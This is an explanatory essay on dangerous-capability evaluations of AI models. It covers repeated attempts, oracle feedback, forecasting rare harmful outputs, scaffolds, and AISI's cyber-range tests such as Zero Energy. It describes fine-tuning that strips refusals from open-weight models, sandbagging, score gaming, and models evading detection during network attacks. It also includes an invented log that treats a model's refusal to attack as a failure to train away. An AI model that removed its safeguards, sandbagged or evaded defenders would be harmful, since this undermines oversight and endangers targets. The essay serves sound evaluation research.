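Feedback made a statistically clear difference to eventual success only on Humanity's Last Exam and SWE-Bench Pro. On Humanity's Last Exam, it nearly tripled the gain. The exam's questions have short answers and the models had no tools, so a model without feedback had little way to tell that it was wrong.

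Oracle feedback also rewards guessing. On a question with four options, a model that is told each time it is wrong will have the answer by the fourth try. McFadyen and colleagues removed the multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam for this reason. An evaluator who gives oracle feedback on a multiple-choice virology test, for example, would learn almost nothing from the final score.

The figures without feedback are generous because a run counted as a success if any of its submissions was correct, even if the model later replaced it with a wrong one. Counting only the first or the last submission lowered the scores on most benchmarks, particularly HealthBench. A user who can't check the answers has to pick one and act on it. *Foundations of the Scaling Law* (2026) gives the example of a model that has a 10% chance of being right per attempt and a selector that recognises a correct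 answer 88% of the time. Ten attempts include a correct answer 65% of the time, but the user ends up with one only 57% of the time. The loss is larger with a worse selector.

So the size of the handicap from oracle feedback depends on whether the attackers could check their own answers. Someone trying to break into a server usually can, because they can see whether a password works and can test an exploit on a private copy of the software before using it on the victim. McFadyen and colleagues regard oracle feedback as most realistic in cases like these, where running code, a formal proof or the output of a tool can show whether an answer is right. In the capture-the-flag exercises, oracle feedback gives the model little information that a real attacker wouldn't soon find out.

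A novice who asks for help with a biological weapon, by contrast, may need weeks of laboratory work to check a single answer. On Humanity's Last Exam, models needed 12 or 13 submissions to get 90% of the benefit of repeated tries. If each check took two weeks, 13 of them would take half a year. An evaluator could still give oracle feedback in a biology test, to be cautious or to save time, but would have to add the time the checks would have taken, much as Clymer and colleagues add the time lost to account bans. Without that correction, the result describes an attacker who can have an infallible expert check each answer immediately.

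### How repeated attempts add up

Evaluators can also give a model several fresh attempts at a task and count it as solved if any attempt succeeds. This measure is called pass@*k*, where *k* is the number of attempts. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), a survey of companies' tests, lists results for 12 attempts on hacking tasks, five on long virology questions, and often only one on tests of whether a model could improve itself.

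Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability *p*. It fails with probability 1 − *p*. If the attempts are independent, all *k* of them fail with probability (1 − *p*)^*k*, so the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*.

With *p* = 0.02 and *k* = 50, this is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64%, so a model that looks almost harmless in a single attempt will probably succeed at least once in fifty attempts.

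The formula applies to one task at a time. Evaluators who put a whole benchmark's average success rate into it will overestimate the gain, because tasks differ in difficulty. Suppose half the tasks have *p* = 0.04 and the other half are impossible for the model, with *p* = 0. The average is still 0.02. After 50 attempts, the model has solved 87% of the possible tasks and none of the others, or 43.5% overall.

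| Attempts | Every task has *p* = 0.02 | Half have *p* = 0.04, half have *p* = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 2% |
| 10 | 18% | 17% |
| 50 | 64% | 43.5% |
| 200 | 98% | 50% |

The two benchmarks give the same score at one attempt and similar scores at ten. *When More Sampling Hurts* (2026) proves that the shortfall can only grow as the tasks become more unequal, if the average success rate stays the same. Tasks the model cannot solve also cap the score, here at 50%, however many attempts it gets.

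The 43.5% figure is right for an attacker who must break into one particular system and can't tell beforehand whether the model is capable of it. A thief who will take money from any company can drop the targets the model can't break into and work on the rest, where the chance of success is 87%. For that thief, both 43.5% and the 64% from the naive formula are too low.

Evaluators usually can't tell impossible tasks from very hard ones. A task with *p* = 0.001 will almost always go unsolved in 16 attempts, just like a task with *p* = 0, but in 1,000 attempts the model would solve it 63% of the time. In *What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify*, Singh and Singh (2026) prove that if a model gets *n* attempts at each task, the counts of successes determine its average success rate for up to *n* attempts, but usually not for more, even with unlimited tasks. They also took public data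 with 10,000 attempts per problem and worked out what an evaluator with only 16 per problem could have concluded. Depending on the model and the benchmark, the highest failure rate at 1,000 attempts that fitted the counts was between 1.5 and more than 2,600 times the lowest.

To forecast further, evaluators have to assume something about how difficulty varies. Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, assume that the tasks' success rates follow a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1. They fit the curve to the counts of successes and make most of their attempts on the hardest tasks, since the easy ones have little effect on the result at large *k*. Their forecasts were more accurate than those of earlier methods, which mostly extended a straight line, but the accuracy depends on the assumed curve.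 Singh and Singh found that on one set of school mathematics problems, a forecast of this type could understate the remaining failures at least 85-fold, which would lead an evaluator to overestimate the model.

All these calculations assume that attempts are independent. Kazdan and colleagues exclude attackers who learn from their failures, who may do better than the formula predicts. A model that makes the same mistake every time will do worse. Grader errors also accumulate over repeated attempts. McFadyen and colleagues estimated that their automatic grader accepted about 0.05% of wrong answers on Humanity's Last Exam. By the same formula, the chance of a false success in the worst case is 0.5% in ten attempts and 4.9% in a hundred.

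Evaluators with a limited token budget must choose between one long run and several short ones. McFadyen and colleagues found that splitting the largest budget into ten runs raised the average score from 42% to 61% on Humanity's Last Exam, but only from 63% to 65% on FrontierMath. Newer models benefited less from the split, and Claude Opus 4.6 did worse with ten short runs than with one long run on both FrontierMath and TerminalBench. The newest models may therefore benefit more from longer runs than from additional short ones.

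### Forecasting rare outputs from a small test

Some failures are so rare that a test of ordinary size will usually miss them. If a model gives a harmful answer to one query in 100,000, a test with 1,000 queries has a 1% chance of finding one. Once users have sent 100,000 queries, the chance that at least one has received a harmful answer is 63%.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, get more information from a small test by measuring how close each query comes to succeeding. They call the chance that a query produces the harmful behaviour its elicitation probability. Evaluators can estimate it by sending the same query many times. If they are interested in one specific answer, they can calculate it from the probabilities the model assigns to each token. The forecast then takes four steps:

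1. Collect perhaps 1,000 queries of the kind users will send, and measure the elicitation probability *p* of each.
2. Convert each probability to a score, *ψ* = −log(−log *p*), which is higher for more dangerous queries.
3. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line, log *S* = *aψ* + *b*, where *S* is the fraction of queries that score higher than *ψ*.
4. Extend the line to *S* = 1/*n*. The score there, −(log *n* + *b*)/*a*, is the forecast for the most dangerous of *n* queries.

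The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with extreme events such as record floods. Under fairly general conditions, the highest values in a large sample follow one of three patterns, and Jones and colleagues assume the one that produces a straight line.

For example, suppose the most dangerous query in 100 works once in a million tries (10⁻⁶), and the most dangerous in 1,000 works once in 10,000 (10⁻⁴). The exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4. If the line continues, the exponent shrinks by a third again with each tenfold increase in queries. The most dangerous of 10,000 queries would then work about once in 460 tries, and the most dangerous of 100,000 about once in 60.

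Jones and colleagues tried this on requests for instructions to make ten dangerous chemicals and nine biological substances. A helpful-only model wrote 100,000 queries for each. The researchers used 100 to 1,000 of these queries to forecast results for sets of 10,000 to 90,000, then compared the forecasts with the actual results. For the most dangerous query, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true probability 72% of the time, rising to 86% when they used 900 queries to forecast for 90,000. Their method, which fitted a curve to only the top ten queries, underestimated the danger in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all of them.

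The average error was 1.7 powers of ten, or a factor of about 50, although most of the probabilities were so small that this made little absolute difference. In most of the tests, Jones and colleagues looked for one exact sentence, which is quicker to compute but misses other wordings of the same instructions. In a smaller experiment, they counted any answer containing a key term, and the method correctly predicted in 75% of cases whether at least one query would work more than half the time.

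A red team can use such forecasts to choose between more queries and better ones. Jones and colleagues imagined a team that could buy either many queries from a cheap model or a tenth to a hundredth as many from a better one. Using the forecasts led to the better purchase 63% of the time, and 79% of the time when one option's worst query was more than a hundred times as dangerous as the other's.

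The method assumes that users will keep sending the same kinds of queries as in the test, so it forecasts what more users will find but doesn't account for attackers who study the model's refusals and change their approach. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) found that estimates of a different rare behaviour, extreme use of computing resources, changed substantially with the choice of prompts. Jones and colleagues also tested only up to three orders of magnitude, while a popular model receives billions of queries a day.

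For a single query, evaluators can use a handicap and then remove its effect exactly. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) describes how to do this by altering a model's internal activity so that it gives harmful answers more often. The evaluators sample from this unsafe version and weight each harmful answer by how likely the original model was to give it, relative to the unsafe version. If the original was a thousand times less likely to give an answer, that answer counts as a thousandth. With 500 samples, they can estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000, whereas 500 samples from the original model would have a 5% chance of containing a harmful answer. This correction requires knowing how likely both versions are to give each answer, and evaluators have no such figures for a human red team.

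## How much do better tools, scaffolds and fine-tuning add?

Besides raising a model's token budget, evaluators can give it better tools, rewrite its scaffold or train it further. In March 2024, METR, a nonprofit that tests how well AI models work on their own, tried to measure how much such changes improve performance.

METR gave versions of GPT-4 195 moderately easy tasks, such as building a small web service, repairing a server and answering hard questions with a browser. In the same simple scaffold, the raw model succeeded about 5% of the time and the version that OpenAI had trained to follow instructions and released in June 2023 about 30%. OpenAI's further training added 26 percentage points (before rounding), about as much as METR's best agent gained from switching from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4.

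METR then tried to improve on OpenAI's work. It changed the prompts, added tools for browsing and editing files, and used 8,947 human ratings to train a second model that picked the best of eight actions at every step. The success rate rose 8 points to 38%, but the gain was not statistically significant. Two popular open-source scaffolds did noticeably worse than METR's simplest one with the same model, so careless changes can easily lower a score.

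METR tentatively concluded that it is hard to improve a model dramatically once its developer has competently trained it to act as an agent. The estimates could be too high or too low. METR spent only a day or two on prompts for the raw model, so better prompting might have shrunk the 26-point gain. But METR could fine-tune GPT-4 only through OpenAI's restricted service, and few of METR's tasks were dangerous. There may be more to gain on tasks that OpenAI had not already trained for.

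### Comparing scaffolds

*Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) tested five newer models in three scaffolds. GAIA tests general assistants with questions that require web searches, reading files and several steps of reasoning. The simplest scaffold, ReAct, is a loop in which the model acts, sees the result and acts again. The second divides the work among a planner, an actor and a rater that reviews progress. In the third, the model writes a full plan before carrying it out. Each model attempted 53 easier and 86 harder questions three times in each scaffold.

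The table shows the difference between each model's best and worst scaffold, in percentage points.

| Model | Easier questions | Harder questions |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 25 | 26 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 13 | 22 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 3 | 28 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 6 | 17 |
| GPT-5.5 | 4 | 6 |

These figures leave out runs affected by a software fault on Anthropic's side. Counting those runs as failures reduces the gap for Opus on the harder questions from 28 points to 14.

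Starace had predicted that more capable models would depend less on their scaffolds. The Claude models fit that prediction on the easier questions, but on the harder ones Opus, the most capable of the three, had the largest gap between scaffolds. It scored 56% with ReAct and 84% with the planner, actor and rater. The better scaffolds also made fewer tool calls, averaging about 9 and 6 per attempt on the harder questions, compared with 22 for ReAct.

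Some of the 28 points may come from differences in tools, since ReAct had a different web tool from the other two scaffolds and no text editor. Starace also left reasoning mode off in all the models to control costs, so a scaffold that makes a model plan may have made up for reasoning the model would normally do by itself.

METR (2026) found much smaller differences when it compared its own general-purpose scaffolds with Claude Code and Codex, the coding products Anthropic and OpenAI tuned for their own models. It measured time horizons and resampled the results to see how often each scaffold came out ahead. With Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Code beat METR's version of ReAct in 50.7% of the samples. With GPT-5, Codex beat Triframe, a more complicated METR scaffold, in only 14.5%. Neither difference was statistically significant. Claude Code's result barely changed when METR quadrupled its token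 budget to 32 million.

The commercial products may have done no better because their makers expect a person to check in on the work. In Codex, GPT-5 sometimes ended a run by offering further help, though no user was there to respond. METR thought that small changes, such as a prompt that discourages giving up early, might have made the products moderately better.

The two studies are compatible if a poor scaffold can lower a model's score by many points while competent scaffolds differ little. But a scaffold that suits one model may not suit another. In METR's preliminary measurements, Opus 4.5 did better with the simple loop and GPT-5 did better with the complicated scaffold. Starace found that Opus 4.7 gained a lot from extra structure, while GPT-5.5 gained hardly anything. Evaluators therefore can't assume that last year's best scaffold will suit this year's model. Starace recommends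 running at least one alternative, which would show whether a score depends heavily on the scaffold.

### Which failures to repair

Evaluators can't try every prompt and scaffold, but the users of a popular model may collectively try a great many. As a shortcut, METR proposes in its elicitation guidelines that evaluators correct only the failures that a little more work would probably remove.

They begin by training the model to follow instructions and use tools, and by giving it the best scaffold they have. If there are several versions of the model, they use the one that scores highest. They divide the tasks into a development set, on which they may try out improvements, and a test set for the final score. They then read the failed runs and sort the failures into three kinds:

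| Kind of failure | Example | On the development set | On the test set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spurious | Submits an answer without checking it, with plenty of tokens left | Fix it | Fix it and rerun, patch it and continue, or count the run as a success |
| Real | Misunderstands a difficult technical concept | Try to fix it | Normally let it stand |
| Trade-off | Checks every step so carefully that it runs out of tokens | Fix it, or decide to patch it in both sets | Let it stand, unless the decision was to patch it |

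A spurious failure has an easy fix that works on almost any task. METR's rule of thumb is that an attentive person with no expertise in the subject could spot and correct it, and that the model keeps making the same mistake in the same direction. Refusals and bugs in the test count as spurious. A real failure has no obvious fix. A trade-off has an easy fix for the task at hand that may cause problems elsewhere. For example, a model that checks its work less will run out of tokens less often but make more mistakes.

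The evaluators keep improving the model on the development set until they have fixed every spurious failure and dealt with the other major causes of failure. If new causes keep appearing, they may stop after dealing with the five most important. On the test set, they record the cause of each failure so that an outsider can check the classification.

Here is an invented log of a model's attempts at ten hacking tasks from a test set. The evaluators have decided not to patch trade-offs.

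| Task | What happened | Kind of failure | Final result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–4 | Solved the task | None | Success |
| 5 | Refused to attack the server | Spurious | Success when rerun after training against refusals |
| 6 | Gave the right answer, which the scoring program rejected because of an extra space | Spurious | Success |
| 7 | Stopped to ask an absent user for permission | Spurious | Failure: told to continue, it misread the flaw |
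| 8 | Ran out of tokens while checking its work | Trade-off | Failure |
| 9 | Misunderstood the encryption | Real | Failure |
| 10 | Forgot a password it had found earlier | Real | Failure |

The raw score is 40%, and the corrected score is 60%. Under METR's rule, the evaluators could also have counted task 7 as a success without continuing the run, for a score of 70%. If they had decided during development to patch trade-offs, they could have counted task 8 as well and reported 80%. Counting a run as a success takes less work than repairing it and is more cautious, but it can credit the model with an ability it lacks. A reader who sees only the final score can't tell which option the evaluators chose.

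Errors like the one in task 6 do happen. In its 2026 comparison, METR rescored some runs because the scoring code had rejected correct answers containing stray spaces or line breaks.

A developer who wanted a low score could abuse these rules by discarding lucky successes and rerunning those tasks. METR therefore treats a score that drops significantly after reruns as evidence of gaming. It also warns about overfitting, or tailoring the prompts or training so closely to the development tasks that the improvement does not carry over to other tasks. A development score well above the test score is a sign of overfitting.

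The evaluators finish by writing a report and attesting that they know of no easy way to improve the model's performance dramatically, and that they believe any safety margin they used is large enough. Ideally, another team then tries to beat their score. Without that check, a team that had made little effort could honestly attest to this, because it would know of few ways to improve the model.

METR describes the guidelines as "somewhat informed and reasoned guesses". When it wrote them, it had not run a full evaluation in this way or tested whether the three kinds of failure behave as expected. The assumption that real failures will persist looks the most doubtful, because a failure that looks real in one scaffold may disappear in another. On GAIA's harder questions, Starace found that models recovered from a tool error and gave the right answer 38% of the time with ReAct, but 57% of the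 time with the planner, actor and rater.

### Matching the effort to the attacker

AISI standardised its elicitation experiments in July 2025 with the checklist mentioned earlier. Its researchers first choose a baseline and a type of analysis, then run a pilot study. They fix obvious failures, make sure the model uses its tools properly, and work through the prompting techniques that might help. They also report failed attempts so that colleagues don't repeat them. AISI cites research in which elicitation improved performance by the same amount as using five to twenty times more training computation would have.

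The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science is a group of nine countries and the European Union. Its *Best Practice* (2026) guidance recommends dividing the tasks into three sets. Evaluators examine two to five tasks closely to see how the model behaves, use 70–80% of the tasks to tune prompts and settings, and keep the other 20–30% for the final score. The network considers reporting a score on the same tasks used for tuning to be one of the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation.

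Splitting the tasks makes the final score less precise. A benchmark of 100 tasks might leave 25 for the last step. If the model solves half of them, the 95% margin of error is about 20 points either way, which is too wide to reliably detect a gain like METR's 8 points. The network calls its percentages a rule of thumb and notes that the number of tasks in a set usually matters more than the set's share of the total.

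AISI also uses elicitation to represent different attackers, who vary in their skill with these techniques, their knowledge of the subject and the computing power they can afford. An evaluator might represent a novice with ordinary prompts, and a well-funded group by having several copies of the model criticise one another's work. If the model reached a dangerous score only in the second set-up, fewer people could misuse it than if ordinary prompts were enough. Readers couldn't see this difference if the evaluator reported only the score from the strongest set-up.

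Open-weight models make it harder to separate attackers by skill. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, by the Chinese organisations Concordia AI and Z.AI, distinguishes four groups:

- ordinary users, who rely on published jailbreaks and other ready-made tools;
- skilled developers, who can fine-tune a model on a single machine;
- professional teams, who can retrain the whole model and build scaffolds for it;
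- well-resourced actors, whose expertise, data and computing power are comparable to a developer's.

A professional team can remove a model's safeguards and publish the modified model, which ordinary users can then download. An evaluator who tested the original model only with a novice's prompts would underestimate what novices could do a few weeks after release.

### What fine-tuning removes and what it adds

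Fine-tuning is the strongest handicap of this kind because it changes the model itself. It can remove refusals and teach the model new skills.

Removing refusals takes little effort. According to the framework, fine-tuning on as few as ten unrelated examples has even defeated leading methods for making a model forget dangerous knowledge. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that many users lack the skill or incentive to remove safeguards from an open-weight model, but that highly motivated attackers are a concern. Those attackers can remove refusals too, so removing them in a test is a handicap only if the model is closed. Fine-tuning can also counter sandbagging.

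Adding skill takes more work than removing refusals. When Wallace and colleagues tested gpt-oss for OpenAI in 2025, they assumed an attacker could spend millions of dollars on computing and collect specialist training data, but couldn't build such a model from scratch. They rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests until it almost never refused, and found that it kept its general abilities. To add skill, they gave it a web browser and trained it on specialist biology tasks, and separately trained it on 264 capture-the-flag cybersecurity exercises.

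They compared the results with three open-weight models (DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking) and with OpenAI's o3, using a helpful-only version of o3 for the biology tests.

The biology scores rose substantially, mostly because the model stopped refusing and could browse the web. On one set of questions, the released model scored zero because it refused to answer, while the fine-tuned model beat the estimated score of human experts. The fine-tuned model beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's four biology tests and scored lower on the other three. On separate tests by the nonprofit SecureBio, it scored about the same as o3 on average and 3 to 5 points higher than DeepSeek with a browser. It was worse than experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures, although OpenAI had trained it specifically for that.

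Training for hacking added little. The released model had never refused the hacking tests, so there were no refusals to remove. Training raised its score on the hardest exercises by less than the margin of error, and it stayed below o3. On simulated networks, none of the models succeeded without hints. Most failures came from general weaknesses, such as managing time badly or abandoning a promising approach too soon. Wallace and colleagues also tried training on another model's successful attempts and letting the model choose the best of several next steps. None of the extra methods added more than four points. As in METR's 2024 experiment, the developer had probably done much of the useful training already.

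Wallace and colleagues may have overstated gpt-oss's lead over the other open-weight models, because they did not fine-tune those models. A determined attacker might also get more out of gpt-oss than they did, because their training data was limited, their scaffolds were simple, and they did not restore the hazardous biology documents that OpenAI had filtered out of the original training data.

OpenAI asked outsiders to check the method before release. METR (2025) made 17 recommendations, of which OpenAI says it adopted nine. One was to check a biology test more thoroughly, and OpenAI corrected a version that had overestimated performance. The review was narrow. OpenAI considered only recommendations it could carry out within 14 working days, and it did not ask METR to consider whether, for example, a biology company might retrain the model heavily and publish the result for others to build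 on.

OpenAI also told METR that it had set internal thresholds in advance for which biology and chemistry results would put gpt-oss at the High level, but it neither shared nor published them. Without them, outsiders can judge how thoroughly OpenAI elicited the model, but not how close the model came to a result that might have stopped the release.

### Later tests of open-weight models

Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights* describes a more limited use of the method. Before releasing Inkling and Inkling-Small, the company fine-tuned versions that would comply with harmful requests and tested them on weapons-related and hacking tasks. The fine-tuned versions provided no new uplift and performed comparably to existing open-weight models. Thinking Machines describes removing refusals but not training the models to get better at the dangerous tasks, so its result is weaker evidence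 about the kind of attacker OpenAI imagined, one with the resources to teach a model new skills.

Some developers try to limit what fine-tuning can add by leaving dangerous material out of the original training data. The evidence that this works is mixed. *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (2025) found that fine-tuning may still let attackers recover harmful abilities in specialised biology models. The framework by Concordia AI and Z.AI cites studies in which models trained on filtered data resisted such attacks far better than models with protections added after training. According to the framework, filtering doesn't stop someone from giving the model the missing information while using it.

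A developer can't tell in advance how well filtering will hold up in its own model, so it has good reason to test the filtering. The framework calls worst-case tests with adversarial fine-tuning a necessary step before an open-weight release.

### Does training reveal an ability or create it?

Suppose a model solves 10% of a set of hacking exercises before fine-tuning and 40% afterwards. A critic might object that the evaluators taught the model a dangerous ability rather than measuring one it already had.

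For an open-weight model, this makes little difference to the risk, since attackers can train the model too. The resources the training required matter more. Almost anyone could reproduce an improvement that took $100 and a public data set, but far fewer people could reproduce one that took $5 million and data that only a few specialists could produce. Evaluators should therefore report the score together with how much money, data and expertise they used.

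The objection is more serious if the model has memorised answers. METR says developers should not train a model on solutions to the test tasks. Wallace and colleagues trained gpt-oss on easier hacking exercises, kept the professional-level ones for the final test, and blocked websites that contained solutions. These precautions make it less likely that a higher score comes from memorised answers, but they can't show whether the model already had the skill or learned it during training.

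The amount of training a model needs can help show whether fine-tuning drew out an existing ability or taught a new one. If a model improves from 10% to 40% after seeing a dozen examples, it probably had most of the ability already. If it needs tens of thousands, it may well have learned something new. Evaluators could also give the same training to a weaker model. If that model reached 40% too, the result would be mostly due to the training. Wallace and colleagues lacked the capacity to train all their comparison models this way, so their study can't settle the question for gpt-oss.

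The critic has a stronger case when the model is closed, because most outsiders can't train it the same way, so a high score may be a false alarm. A low score is more reassuring, unless bad training has damaged the model. Evaluators who follow METR's guidelines would notice such damage if they also tested the original model, because they have to report the version that performs best.

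## What do tests show when safeguards are off and nobody is defending?

More tokens, better tools and extra training strengthen the attacker. Evaluators can also help the attacker by weakening the defence. In a hacking test, the developer's safeguards may stop the model from attacking, and the target's own security may stop the attack from working. Evaluators often remove parts of both defences to study one part of an attack at a time.

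| Handicap | Question it isolates | Question it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards switched off | What could the model do for someone who got past its safeguards? | How hard is it to get past them? |
| No security team | Can the model find a way through the network and follow it to the end? | Would anyone notice and stop it in time? |
| No penalty for setting off alarms | Can the model finish the attack by any means, however noisy? | Could it finish quietly? |
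| A foothold inside the network | What can the model do once it is inside? | Can it get in? |

Suppose a criminal has a 10% chance of getting past a model's safeguards. The model then has a 30% chance of getting into a company's network, a 90% chance of reaching the valuable data from there, and a 20% chance of doing so before the security team steps in. The chance that the whole attack succeeds is 0.1 × 0.3 × 0.9 × 0.2, or about 0.5%. An evaluator who switched off the safeguards, started the model inside the network and left out the security team would report a 90% success rate.

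The 90% is a correct answer to a narrow question, and it stays useful when other parts of the defence change. For example, if someone publishes a reliable way around the safeguards, the first factor rises to 100% and the chance of a successful attack to 5.4%. An evaluator who had tested only the whole attack would have seen it fail almost every time and had no warning of this increase.

### The Last Ones

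AISI tests hacking ability on simulated company networks, which it calls cyber ranges. In The Last Ones, a 32-step attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours, AISI planted a route for models to find. AISI says its ranges at the time started the model at the point where an attacker first gains access to the network.

Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish the attack in April 2026. It succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts, according to the AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. The test had no active defenders or defensive tools, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI therefore concluded only that the model could attack small, weakly defended networks once someone had gained access to them, and could not say whether it would succeed against a well-defended network.

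Counting completed steps gave AISI more information than counting successes. Mythos Preview completed 22 steps on average, and the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, completed 16. If AISI had counted only successes, Opus would have scored zero, the same as a model that couldn't complete the first step.

A newer version of Mythos Preview finished in 6 of 10 attempts, according to *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*. This is weak evidence of improvement because there were so few attempts, even though the observed success rate doubled. If the two versions were equally capable, a gap at least this wide would still occur about 37% of the time.

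A second range, Cooling Tower, shows why evaluators might give a model a foothold. It simulates an attack on industrial control systems, and the first version of Mythos Preview failed it. The model got stuck in the office part of the network, so AISI learned little about its ability to attack industrial equipment. Starting the model beyond the office network would have tested that ability directly.

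AISI expected ranges without defences to become too easy to tell the best models apart, and planned to build harder ones.

### Zero Energy

The hardest of these so far is Zero Energy, which simulates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. The AI Security Institute (AISI) spent five months designing, building and securing it. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that AISI built it with the security firm SpecterOps and that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design. According to AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the aim is to find out whether models can discover and exploit a route through a network where nobody has planted one.

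AISI tested three OpenAI models without the cyber safeguards that OpenAI applies in public use. They had no human help and no internet access. The network had automated security controls, but no security team was watching it. The results appear in the AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), and Constantin gives the median times and costs:

| Model | Runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
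|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

An infrastructure fault ended GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run early. Most headlines reported GPT-6.2 Astra's best run, which took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50, but its median run took nearly three times as long. Some reports compared those five hours with the five months of human work. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) objects that the five months were spent building the network, not attacking it, so the comparison doesn't show how much faster the model is than a human hacker.

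A model with a true success rate of 78% would still have about a 5% chance of succeeding in all twelve runs, so this result doesn't prove that the model would always succeed. But even 78% would be a large advance on April's results, since the earlier models had a planted route to find and a weaker network to attack. AISI says it can't quantify how much harder Zero Energy is.

Failure is harder to interpret in Zero Energy, which has no planted route, than in The Last Ones, where a model that fails has missed a route the designers know exists. If all three models had failed in Zero Energy, nobody could have said whether the models were too weak or there was no route through the network. The Astra models' success showed that a route existed and that GPT-5.6 Sol had missed it. AISI acknowledges that Sol might still have found it with more time, more tokens or different prompts.

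How the Astra models succeeded may matter as much as their score. AISI saw them form and test hypotheses about the network and build or repair their own tools, which it had not seen models do in its ranges before. A model that can only repeat known techniques becomes less dangerous as companies learn to block them, but a model that does its own research could keep finding new techniques.

### An accidental head start

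AISI misconfigured the network, which gave the models more initial access to internal systems than intended. The models still had no login credentials, but according to Thesis9, AISI says they effectively began from "assumed compromise", as if an attacker already had a foothold.

Evaluators often provide a foothold deliberately, but here it was an unplanned handicap that AISI had not designed the test to account for. A model that starts outside the network has to get in before it can move around inside. The Astra models' success shows that they could move around inside from the position they were given, but not how often they would have got in from outside. It isn't certain that the network has a way through from the intended starting point, because the routes the models found may have depended on the extra access.

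The costs are also hard to interpret. The median of $168 excludes the cost of gaining access, so the full attack would probably cost more.

The mistake makes GPT-5.6 Sol's failure more informative, though, because Sol failed even with a head start. It also hardly weakens the comparison between the models if all three had the same access. The Astra models were clearly better than Sol at the part of the attack that AISI did test.

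Starting inside the network matters more for OpenAI's Critical rating. OpenAI says a model can reach that level by devising and carrying out a new attack on a hardened target from beginning to end, given only a high-level goal. AISI considers the Zero Energy result evidence that both Astra models can do this, but an attack that starts inside the network arguably skips the beginning. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security company Irregular, reported that GPT-6 Astra could not successfully attack fully hardened targets. The extra access might explain why AISI got a different result, or the two organisations may have used "hardened" to mean different things.

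AISI plans to test the next version of the range from two starting points, one outside the network and one with a foothold. Here is an invented set of results:

| Starting point | Runs | Got inside | Finished the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside | 20 | 5 | 4 |
| Foothold | 20 | All started inside | 18 |

From these figures, an evaluator could conclude that the network's outer defences stop most attacks and its inner defences stop very few. That conclusion needs both rows. The first has only five runs that got inside, too few for a good estimate of what the model can do there, while the second has twenty such runs but no information about getting in. Zero Energy has so far produced results close to the second row.

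The two rows won't be perfectly consistent. A model that has to break in uses part of its token budget doing so, and the access it gains may be worse than the foothold evaluators would give it. In the example, 80% of the runs that broke in finished, compared with 90% of those that started inside. With so few runs, the difference could be due to chance, but a larger gap would suggest that the foothold was too generous.

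A high score on a test that starts from a foothold would be worrying even if the model could never break in by itself. An attacker may buy a stolen password or get help from an employee, and then need the model only for the steps after entry.

### What a security team would change

Zero Energy's results do not show whether a model could avoid detection, keep its access or do real damage in a live network. A security team could greatly reduce an attack's chance of success. Suppose an attack takes 30 actions, and each has a 5% chance of leading the team to shut the attacker out. An attack that always works on an undefended network would then succeed about 21% of the time (0.95³⁰). If a stealthier attacker cut the risk to 1% per action, the attack would succeed about 74% of the time.

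A model's skill at hiding matters a great deal, and it may not improve as fast as its skill at breaking in. When Irregular tested the two skills separately, GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on finding and exploiting software flaws, up from 85% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra scored 52% on evading detection, and Sol scored 51%. The difference between the two models might therefore be smaller with a security team watching than Zero Energy suggests.

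Evaluators can't find out how stealthy a model is by counting the alarms it set off in an undefended test. The model has little reason to avoid alarms when nobody will respond, and it might behave quite differently if they could end the run. A proper test would add a team that responds, or at least stop the run after a certain number of alarms. Avoiding alarms would probably also make the model slower and more expensive to run.

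Speed can partly make up for poor stealth. GPT-6 Astra's median run lasted almost two days, while GPT-6.2 Astra's lasted less than one. A company that reviews its alarms every morning would have had at least one chance to catch the first, but could easily miss the second. According to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026), the NCSC thinks attacks by current models would probably be detectable, but KBY points out that this helps only if defenders respond in time.

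### A floor for ability

AISI describes its findings as "a floor, not a ceiling", referring to the models' ability. The findings are a weaker guide to how often an attack would succeed against a defended company, because the test had no security team, no safeguards and an accidental head start.

A model that solves Zero Energy can do at least what that network required. Success on an easier test also establishes a minimum level of ability, though a lower one. A model may be able to do much more than the minimum, but a test it passes every time can't show how much more. AISI believes the models' abilities probably do go further.

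Adding a good security team to Zero Energy would probably lower the success rate or leave it unchanged. The 12 out of 12 result is therefore closer to an upper limit for a defended version of the same network.

For other networks it is neither, because Zero Energy is easier to attack than a typical company in some ways and harder in others:

| Condition in Zero Energy | Likely effect compared with attacking a real company |
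|---|---|
| No security team | Easier |
| Extra access at the start | Easier |
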